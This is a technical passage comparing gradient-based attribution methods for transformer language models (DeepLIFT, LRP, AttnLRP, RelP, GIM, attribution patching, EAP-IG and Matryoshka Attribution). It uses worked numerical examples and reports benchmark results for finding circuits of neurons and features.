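In the 2018 digit test, DeepLIFT did as well as conductance with 100 steps but needed only one backward pass. It is one of the methods that run the model forwards as usual but change the rules of the backward pass. These methods compute one modified gradient, then multiply it by the unit's activation or by the activation's change from a baseline.

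An ordinary backward pass through $y = f(x)$ multiplies the incoming gradient by the slope $f'(x)$, and a modified rule replaces that slope with a different factor. The table compares three rules on SiLU, the function $x\,\sigma(x)$ used in Llama's MLPs, at $x = -2$ with a baseline of 0. SiLU's output at $x = -2$ is −0.24.

| Rule | Factor | Factor at $x = -2$ | Score of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $f'(x)$ | −0.09 | +0.18 |
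| DeepLIFT's Rescale rule | $\dfrac{f(x) - f(x')}{x - x'}$ | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| LRP's identity rule | $\dfrac{f(x)}{x}$ | 0.12 | −0.24 |

The gradient gives the wrong sign because SiLU decreases just to the right of −2 before it rises back to 0. The other two rules give the same result whenever $f(0) = 0$ and the baseline is 0.

### DeepLIFT's multipliers

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It runs the model on a baseline and on the actual input, and records how much each unit changes. The multiplier from one unit to another is the contribution of the first unit's change to the second unit's change, divided by the first unit's change. For a linear layer the multiplier is the weight. For a function of one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule uses the ratio in the table. Multipliers combine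 as gradients do, by multiplying along each route and adding up the routes:

$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}.$$

The resulting scores satisfy completeness.

For $y = \max(0, x - 10)$ with a baseline of 0, the output at $x = 12$ is 2, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is $2/12$ and $x$ scores 2. Gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 12. The gradient-times-input score jumps from 0 at $x = 9.9$ to 10.1 at $x = 10.1$, where DeepLIFT's score is 0.1.

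The Rescale rule also handles saturation. Suppose the output is $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, which reaches 1 as soon as either input is 1. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the ReLU's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is 0.5, so each input gets a score of 0.5. Gradient times input gives both inputs a score of 0, and ablating either one alone doesn't change the output.

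These ratios are also why DeepLIFT is not implementation invariant, as the earlier pair of equivalent networks shows:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). In $f$, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2. This ratio scales both features' contributions, 3 and −1, to give scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the outer ReLU has a ratio of 1. The inner ReLU on $x_1 - 1$ affects only $x_1$. Its input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3, so the scores are 2 and −1.

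In a chain of single-input functions, the intermediate changes cancel, since $\frac{\Delta z}{\Delta y}\cdot\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x}$. Problems arise when several inputs feed into one nonlinear unit, because they all share that unit's ratio.

DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative changes entering a unit separately. It averages the effect of each change with and without the other, which amounts to a small Shapley calculation inside the unit. Suppose a network computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, with inputs 3 and 1. The Rescale rule gives scores of 0 and 1. With RevealCancel, the positive change of 3 adds 3 to the ReLU's output on its own and 2 when the negative change is present, for an average of 2.5. The negative change has an average effect of −0.5, so each input scores 0.5. However, RevealCancel can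 give credit to noise that never pushes the unit over its threshold.

These rules cover linear layers and functions of one input. A transformer also multiplies activations together, so it needs further rules.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. LRP starts with the target's value, called relevance, and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. The guiding principle is conservation: the relevance in every layer should add up to the same total. For a linear unit $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$, the standard $\varepsilon$-rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input added:

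$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs add 6 and −2 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive relevances of 12 and −4. Any constant $b_j$ also receives a share, and that share does not reach the inputs. A function with one input passes all its relevance to that input, as in the identity rule above.

In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, LRP without $\varepsilon$ reduces to gradient times input, because $f(x)/x$ for a ReLU is 1 or 0, the same as its slope. In the example with a threshold of 10, LRP therefore gives $x$ a score of 12 and the constant a score of −10. LRP differs from gradient times input only at other kinds of operations, and transformers have several of these.

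Some LRP variants favour positive contributions to reduce noise. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) argues against many such rules. If a rule uses only positive weights, the backward pass multiplies a series of non-negative matrices. A long product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, so the pattern of scores is nearly the same whichever output is being explained. DeepLIFT avoids this because its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative contributions mix, and a version without the mixing did converge. The LRP methods for language models described below use both positive and negative weights, so the objection does not apply to them directly.

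### Normalisation, attention and softmax

Where a transformer rescales the residual vector, the gradient-times-input scores add up to nearly zero. In the earlier example, $x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ at (1, 1), they are 0.35 and −0.35, although the output is 0.71. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed treating the denominator as a constant in the backward pass. The scores then become 0.71 and 0, which add up to the output. However, $x_2$ scores 0 even though removing it would raise the output to 1.

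*XAI for Transformers* also treats attention weights as constants, so each head becomes a fixed weighted sum of the value vectors it reads. The weights come from comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. Because the weights are held constant, no relevance reaches the query or the keys.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tried to restore that route in *AttnLRP*. Their method gives half of the relevance of each product of attention weight and value to the weight and half to the value. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax that produced them. If $a_i$ is the attention score for position $i$ and $s_i$ the resulting weight, the rule is

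$$R_{a_i} = a_i\Bigl(R_{s_i} - s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Bigr).$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this rule from gradient times input. The slope of $s_j$ with respect to $a_i$ is $s_i(1 - s_i)$ when $j = i$ and $-s_i s_j$ otherwise. Multiplying each slope by the gradient at the weight $s_j$, summing over $j$, and multiplying by $a_i$ gives the rule. Finally, AttnLRP splits each attention score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

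The softmax rule does not conserve relevance among the attention scores. The softmax gives each of $N$ positions a weight of $1/N$ even when every score is zero, so Achtibat and colleagues assign the relevance that is not due to the scores to a constant term. Because it relies on the gradient, the rule also fails when attention is saturated.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts this treatment with the frozen version, which sends nothing through the attention weights. AttnLRP did better in Achtibat and colleagues' own tests. They removed tokens from Wikipedia text in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured the area between Llama 2 7B's two confidence curves. The area was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 with frozen attention and 4.05 for integrated gradients. On a question-answering task with Mixtral 8x7B, the top-scoring token fell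 within the answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with frozen attention. Mixtral also multiplies activations in its feed-forward blocks and in the network that routes tokens between them, so attention may account for only part of that gap.

### RelP's rules for a Llama model

RelP, short for relevance patching, applies LRP's rules to the estimation of patching effects. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method concurrently, were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. For a Llama-type model it has four rules:

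| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i / \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | Treat the denominator as a constant |
| SiLU | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | Treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk}\,v_k$ | Treat the attention weights $A_{qk}$ as constants |
| Product in the gated MLP | $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ | Halve the gradient to each factor |

Linear layers keep their ordinary gradients. In PyTorch, a programmer can freeze a quantity by detaching it from the backward pass, which leaves its value unchanged. The score of unit $v$ is then

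$$\mathrm{RelP}_v = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial F_{\text{rep}}}{\partial v},$$

where $F_{\text{rep}}$ is the target computed by this replacement model, which has the same outputs as the original on the prompt but a different backward pass. $\Delta v$ is the unit's activation minus its activation on a counterfactual prompt, or simply its activation when there is no counterfactual.

RelP can also score the connection between two neurons by taking the later neuron's activation as the target. Blocking the backward pass at the MLPs between them gives the direct effect, which passes only through attention and the residual stream, while the score without this block gives the total effect.

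### Why the gradient must be halved

With $s = \sigma(g)$ frozen, a Llama MLP neuron is $h = s\,g\,u$, where $g = \sum_i a_i x_i$ and $u = \sum_i b_i x_i$ are linear functions of the block's input. By the product rule,

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = s\,(a_i u + b_i g).$$

Multiply by $x_i$ and sum over the inputs:

$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = s\,(g u + u g) = 2h.$$

The inputs' scores add up to twice the neuron's value, so halving the gradient makes them add up to the value itself. The factor of two also follows from Euler's theorem. Doubling every input multiplies $h$ by four, so $h$ is homogeneous of degree two, and for such functions gradient times input sums to twice the output.

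Without the half rule, a route's score doubles at every gated MLP it passes through. The score is 32 times too large for a route through five MLPs, but correct for one that bypasses them along the residual stream. The error therefore changes the ranking of units as well as the size of their scores.

For the earlier two-neuron network, $F = \frac{1}{2}h_1 h_2$ with activations of 2 and 1, gradient times activation gives scores of (1, 1). The half rule gives (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to the output of 1. These scores match layer integrated gradients, because integrating along a straight line from zero assigns half of the product to each factor. But removing either neuron alone lowers the output by 1, so in this network the half rule matches ablation less closely than gradient times activation does.

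Arora and colleagues use the proof to show that RelP satisfies completeness. The proof applies to scores measured from zero in a model whose layers have no constant terms. Completeness is not guaranteed when the scores compare two prompts. For example, suppose two factors are 2 and 3 on the original prompt, and only the second changes, to 0 on the counterfactual. Their product falls by 6. The ordinary gradient estimate is $2 \times 3 = 6$, but the half rule gives 3 to the factor that changed and nothing to the other.

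### What frozen attention leaves out

In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". With attention frozen, RelP can assign credit to the information the head copied, but not to whatever made the head attend to "Nobel". A neuron whose only role is to direct that head's attention therefore receives a score of exactly zero.

The earlier two-position head shows how large the omission can be. Let its output be $\sigma(d)\,v$, with $v = 1$ on both prompts. On the original prompt $d = 6$ and the output is 0.9975, while on the counterfactual $d = 0$ and the output is 0.5. RelP gives $d$ a score of 0 because it freezes the weight $\sigma(d)$, and gives $v$ a score of 0 because $v$ does not change. The scores sum to 0 although the output changes by 0.4975, which violates both completeness and sensitivity(a).

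Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's improvement over the ordinary gradient estimate was smaller for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They suggest that analyzing gradients in attention more closely and choosing rules more carefully could help.

### GIM and attention that compensates

Restoring the ordinary gradient through attention does not solve the problem, because attention can compensate when a position is suppressed, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.495 each, and both carry the same useful information. A third position has a weight of 0.01 and carries none. Suppressing one useful position shifts most of its weight to the other, so the output falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. Suppressing both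 shifts all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

If $g_k$ is the gradient of the target with respect to the weight on position $k$, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to an attention score as

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Positions with similar information have similar values of $g$, so their terms are close to zero, while those with different information contribute little because their weights are small. In the example, the gradient for either useful position is $0.495 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.005$.

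Edin and colleagues' method, gradient interaction modifications (GIM), recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature for the backward pass. This makes the weights more equal and is meant to approximate the effect of suppressing several attention scores together. With their temperature of 2, the weights in the example become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the same formula gives 0.031, about six times as much as before. GIM also freezes the normalisation factor and halves the gradient at three products: query times key, attention weight times value, and the gated product in the MLP.

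| Operation | AttnLRP | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Frozen factor | Frozen factor | Frozen factor |
| SiLU | Identity rule | Frozen gate (equivalent) | Ordinary gradient |
| Gated product | Halved | Halved | Halved |
| Attention weights | Gradient through softmax, halved at products | Frozen | Gradient at higher temperature, halved at products |

Edin and colleagues found this compensation in every input they examined, and it occurred between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. Their thresholds for counting a case were somewhat arbitrary, but in the cases they counted, suppressing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone.

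The temperature change nevertheless contributes less to GIM's accuracy than the two older corrections. Edin and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured how far the model's confidence fell when they deleted the highest-scoring input tokens. Larger falls are better, and these are averages over their six datasets:

| Version | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.68 | 0.70 |
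| Without the higher temperature | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Without the halving | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.46 | 0.55 |

GIM did better without its new component, the temperature, on the smaller Qwen model. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the temperature helped on five of the six datasets. These tests scored input tokens, so they do not show how much the temperature matters for hidden units.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM always assumes the competing attention scores change together, which is wrong when an intervention affects only one score. They also call the halving too coarse, because a component's output may feed mainly into the query or the key.

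### Speed and lower noise against the axioms

RelP needs one backward pass, plus a forward pass for each of the two prompts. Arora and colleagues' version of integrated gradients takes 10 backward passes, and Captum's default takes 50. RelP also has no step count to tune or integration error to check. It reduces computation most when researchers repeat the attribution over thousands of prompts or, as with connections between neurons, over many targets.

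Accuracy is a stronger argument for these rules than speed. In deep networks, small changes in the input can change the gradient erratically, which makes the scores noisy. But some of the error is systematic, such as the doubling at products and the cancellation at normalisation, and the rules remove it directly. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report a correlation with patching of 0.956 for RelP, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient estimate. Removing random noise from a roughly correct estimate would produce a much smaller gain.

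The main theoretical drawback is the loss of implementation invariance. If a network computes $xyz$ as $(xy)z$, halving at each product assigns $x$, $y$ and $z$ shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 of the output. If it computes $x(yz)$, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each factor 1/3 in both cases. Someone who compares two architectures with RelP could therefore mistake a difference in how they arrange their arithmetic for a difference in what they rely on. This matters less for a single trained model, because its internal arrangement is part of what a circuit analysis aims to describe.

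The rules also require expert choices for each architecture. Edin and colleagues could not test AttnLRP on Gemma models because nobody had implemented it for those models. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) describe AttnLRP, GIM and RelP as manual modifications of the backward pass, and instead train a mask to identify which units matter. Their method outperformed AttnLRP and GIM, but it took 5,000 training steps in the tests on individual neurons, so it loses most of the speed advantage of those methods.

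Giving up the axioms is usually worthwhile for someone who wants a shortlist of neurons to test by intervention. A score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high, because it keeps the neuron off the shortlist instead of just leading to a wasted test. Freezing attention makes the score too low for every neuron that acts by directing attention. A second backward pass with the attention weights unfrozen would help find those neurons. That would take two passes instead of RelP's one, compared with the ten that integrated gradients needed.

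## Whether scores predict the effect of changing a component

People who shortlist neurons by score expect the output to change when they change a high-scoring neuron but not a low-scoring one. They are treating each score as an estimate of a causal effect, which researchers can test by intervening on the model. One test is to patch single components and compare the measured effects with the scores. Another is to keep only the top-scoring components, replace everything else, and see whether the model still behaves as before. Attribution methods can rank differently on the two tests.

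### Attribution patching

Let $n$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $n'$ its activation on a counterfactual prompt. Run the model on the original prompt, but set the component to $n + t(n' - n)$, and call the resulting target $\varphi(t)$. The effect of patching is

$$I = \varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = \int_0^1 \varphi'(t)\,dt.$$

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, assumes that the slope stays at its starting value $\varphi'(0)$. By the chain rule, the estimate is

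$$\hat I = (n' - n)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial n},$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. If $\varphi$ is smooth, the error is half its second derivative at some point between 0 and 1, so the estimate is exact when the target is linear in the component. For example, suppose the target is $3n + n^2$ and patching changes $n$ from 1 to 0. The target falls by 4, but the gradient at $n = 1$ is 5, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 5.

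If a component's effect is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest, its average effect is zero even though it matters on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the estimates. They then measure the effects directly by patching components, starting with those that have the largest estimates. This step, which they call verification, identifies overestimates but cannot recover a component ranked too low to be patched. To check for such components, they patch random subsets of the remaining ones and use the results to put a statistical bound on any large effects they have missed.

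### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturated attention. Patching $d$ from 6 to 0 cuts the earlier attention weight $\sigma(d)$ from 0.9975 to 0.5. If the target rises by 4 for each unit of weight, this patch lowers the target by 1.99, but attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.06.

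The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. In the example, this gives $(0.5 - 0.9975) \times 4 = -1.99$, which is exact because everything after the weight is linear. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The second reason is that effects along different routes can cancel. Suppose patching a neuron raises the target by 10 directly through the residual stream and lowers it by 9 through a later MLP, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the effect through the MLP by 10%, the estimated total is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, which is 90% too low.

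AtP\* deals with this using a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the neuron is in layer 3 of a ten-layer model and the later MLP is in layer 7. Blocking layer 3 gives 0, blocking layer 7 gives 10, and blocking any of the other eight layers gives 0.1. The score is $10.8/9 = 1.2$, high enough for someone to notice the neuron. This score does not estimate the total effect, and it is close to 1 here only by coincidence.

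To test whether cancellation explained the misses, Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons whose ranks GradDrop had greatly improved. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if cancellation was the cause. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the miss, the effects that cancelled must all have passed through later layers.

### What EAP-IG adds

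Many circuit searches score the connections between components, called edges, as well as the components themselves. A component's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so one can replace component $u$'s contribution to component $v$'s input alone. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of this replacement as the change in $u$'s output times the gradient of the target with respect to $v$'s input, and it scores every edge with one set of forward and backward passes.

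Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG in 2024. It replaces the single gradient with an average over several points between the counterfactual and original prompts. Its two versions, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations, differ in the same way as IG-inputs and IG-activations. Averaging reduces the saturation problem. For the same attention weight, averaging the gradients at $d = 1.2$, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 raises the estimate from 0.015 to 0.35, closer to the true change of 0.4975.

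EAP-IG-inputs, however, moves the whole prompt, so other components move too. Suppose the target is $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$, the saturating function from the DeepLIFT example. Both units are 0 on the counterfactual and 1 on the original. Patching either unit alone changes nothing, but patching both lowers the target by 1. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each unit scores 0.5. This score is wrong as a prediction of patching one unit, but a researcher looking for a circuit can learn from it that the two units matter together, which attribution patching would miss.

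### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues ablate components by setting them to their average activation over a dataset. Let $m(M)$ be the average target for the full model, $m(C)$ its value when everything outside circuit $C$ is ablated, $m(\bar C)$ its value when the circuit itself is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when all the candidate components are ablated. Then

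$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Completeness here measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit, so lower is better. It is unrelated to the axiom of the same name, which says that scores add up to the change in the target. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if the logit difference is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 for the circuit alone and 1.4 for the model without the circuit, then faithfulness is $(4.6 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.9$ and completeness is $(1.4 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.1$.

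Both faithfulness and completeness are needed because a model can have backup mechanisms. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and either is sufficient, a circuit containing only one copy has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because the other copy still performs the task when the circuit is removed.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested circuits on subject-verb agreement, using four sentence templates. In the simplest, "The parents" should lead to "are" and the counterfactual "The parent" to "is". Harder templates put another noun between subject and verb. The target was the logit difference between the two verb forms. For each template, they scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts, took the $k$ highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. They repeated this for different values of $k$.

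With integrated gradients (IG-activations), circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because neurons, unlike output coordinates, are a privileged basis, meaning that the model tends to align useful features with them. The scores fit this explanation. Neuron scores were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few high-scoring neurons accounted for more of the total.

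With RelP, about 200 of the model's MLP neurons (fewer than one in 2,000) were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. But the test ablated only other MLP neurons and left attention working normally, so these neurons don't fully explain how the model handles agreement.

RelP also did better than integrated gradients when Arora and colleagues scored neurons without counterfactual prompts, and when they set ablated units to zero instead of their average. They then compared RelP with IG-inputs for scoring connections, starting from the top 1,000 neurons. RelP's direct-effect version did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections, which is still far too many for anyone to read.

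### SAE features as units

Many researchers avoid neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions:

$$x = \sum_k f_k\,d_k + b + e.$$

Here $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, $d_k$ is that feature's direction, $b$ is a constant, and $e$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE does not reproduce. Most of the $f_k$ are zero on any given input.

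Gradient methods extend easily to SAE features. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a feature's activation $f_k$ is the dot product of the feature's direction $d_k$ with the gradient with respect to $x$. For example, if the gradient with respect to $x$ is (1, 2), a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) whose activation rises from 0 to 3 has an attribution-patching score of $3 \times (0.6 + 1.6) = 6.6$.

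In the agreement tests, integrated gradients found somewhat smaller circuits with SAE features than with neurons. RelP closed the gap because it clearly improved the results for neurons, but improved those for SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and those for SAEs on the residual stream not at all. The finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features therefore depends on the attribution method. However, the set-up may have favoured the SAEs, because Arora and colleagues included the error $e$ in a circuit as a single unit if its score was high enough, even though it is an entire vector.

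Tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results for neurons. These tests used the same agreement task, so the result might not hold for less regular behaviour.

### Two methods, nearly the same neurons

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) compared RelP and integrated gradients neuron by neuron on the same kind of task. They used Pythia-1B, a small open model, and sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is". They scored the neurons on 400 pairs of prompts, with eight steps for integrated gradients. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

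Yao and colleagues then built a circuit from one attention head and 18 neurons. Testing the 35 neurons ranked highest by either method would have covered all 18. This overlap is a little more informative because they had chosen some candidates with a different, supervised method.

Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced the model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in log probability, from 3.48 to 0.76, a fall of 78%. Patching in activations from the sentence with the other number (singular or plural) moved the preference to −2.29. Changing the subject would have moved it to −3.48, so the circuit accounted for 83% of the shift. A circuit with the same head and all the MLP neurons in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, scored 83% and 88% on the two tests.

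Two rankings can agree closely on the top few neurons but much less when more neurons are included. Yao and colleagues found that the direct-effect and total-effect versions of RelP shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. The paper does not report how closely RelP and integrated gradients agreed beyond the top 50.

RelP does not return a small circuit for every model. At training step 2,000, Pythia-1B already handled subject-verb agreement well, but reaching 50% on both tests took the top 555 neurons at the subject's position, compared with 31 by the end of training.

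### A tie on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare circuit-finding methods on shared tasks. One task is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to" with "Anna". The others are multiple-choice questions, arithmetic, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

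MIB ablates components by giving them their counterfactual values, and it summarises faithfulness over circuits of every size. If $C_k$ contains the top-scoring proportion $k$ of the components or edges, then

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \bigl|1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\bigr|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit performs the task, so higher is better, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit is from matching the full model, so lower is better. The two can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. For example, if faithfulness is 0.5 for half the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is a respectable 1, but CMD is 0.5.

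Arora and colleagues ran RelP on edges between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared its CMD with MIB's published results:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
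| EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The paper describes RelP as the best-performing method, but it only ties with plain EAP on average. The methods barely differed on the first two tasks. RelP was ahead on the ARC challenge set and behind on multiple choice and ARC easy. Its clear advantage for individual neurons therefore does not carry over to connections between large components. Averaging gradients along a path did not help here either, since both versions of EAP-IG did worse than EAP.

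### Learning the ranking instead

*Matryoshka Attribution*, from September 2026, abandons fixed formulas and trains the scores. Arora and colleagues start every unit's score $s_j$ at zero and repeat four steps:

1. Draw a random budget $k$, the number of units to keep.
2. Give each unit a weight $\sigma(s_j + c)$, with the constant $c$ chosen so that the weights add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each unit set to a mixture of its computed value and its counterfactual value, in proportion to its weight.
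4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to increase the logit difference.

With scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1.5, $c$ is 0 and the weights are 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12. Adding 10 to every score would leave these weights unchanged. Only the differences between scores are therefore meaningful, and the sum of the scores does not explain the change in the target.

Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the method's expected scores are proportional to a weighted form of integrated gradients minus its average over the units. Further training moves the scores away from this form because each step's gradients depend on the mask that the scores have produced so far.

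The version for edges ranks first on MIB's public leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. Its average CPR is 5.6, and the runner-up's is 1.95. Arora and colleagues nevertheless criticise CPR because faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide low values at others. They also object that CPR weights sizes linearly, so circuits with more than half the components account for half the score, and those with less than 1% for less than a hundredth. Even a random order gets about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from roughly 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

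A CPR of 5.6 also means that the circuits behave very differently from the full model. CPR is the average faithfulness and CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so CMD must be at least about 4.6. A random order would do far better on CMD.

Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness. It is how often a circuit prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count much more. The table shows averages of their per-task results. For heads and MLP blocks, the averages cover twelve combinations of task and model. For neurons and SAE features, they cover eight agreement and arithmetic tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives CPR, then compactness, and higher is better for both.

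| Method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change in activation | 0.5, 0.15 | 1.5, 0.48 | 1.1, 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.3, 0.47 | 1.5, 0.60 | 1.2, 0.57 |
| Expected gradients | 1.3, 0.46 | 1.5, 0.60 | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 1.3, 0.43 | 1.6, 0.54 | not tested |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.1, 0.48 | 6.2, 0.56 | 5.8, 0.47 |

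The learned masks scored much higher on CPR, but they were trained on almost the same quantity, the logit difference averaged over circuit sizes. Integrated gradients did better on compactness for neurons and SAE features. When small budgets were drawn more often, the learned masks' compactness for neurons rose to just over 0.61, slightly above integrated gradients, but their CPR fell to 3.9.

Another test suggests that the high CPR comes largely from the training objective. On ten tasks with heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues trained the masks to minimise CMD instead of maximising the logit difference. CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.96, while compactness stayed at 0.52. The small circuits preserved the model's answers just as often, but without inflating the logit difference.

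### Which gradient details matter

In the same experiments, integrated gradients had an average CPR for heads and MLP blocks of 0.82 with five steps, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. Five steps were too few, and more than ten brought no benefit. Expected gradients reached 1.31 with one random point per example, using a tenth of the computation of ten-step integrated gradients.

Arora and colleagues tested conductance on transformers. With five steps, it averaged 0.83, against 0.82 for IG-inputs. They conclude that the two methods agree strongly in practice, although their scores differed more on individual tasks. Conductance scored 0.62 against 0.39 for IG-inputs on Llama's indirect-object task, but 0.26 against 0.48 on its addition task. Comparing ten-step versions would be fairer.

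RelP did poorly on these large components, with an average CPR of 0.72. Unfreezing the attention weights, so that the ordinary gradient passes through them, raised the average only to 0.85 and made RelP much worse on Llama's indirect-object task. AttnLRP, which also halves the gradient at the products inside attention, averaged 1.32. Unfreezing attention alone is therefore unlikely to make RelP work well on whole heads and blocks.

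AtP\* had almost no advantage over attribution patching here. On the eight combinations with results for both, their CPRs differed by at most 0.03. This is a weak test of AtP\*'s attention correction, which applies to individual queries and keys rather than whole heads.

The ranking of methods also depends on the ablation. When Arora and colleagues set the left-out units to zero instead of to their counterfactual values, AttnLRP did much better than expected gradients.

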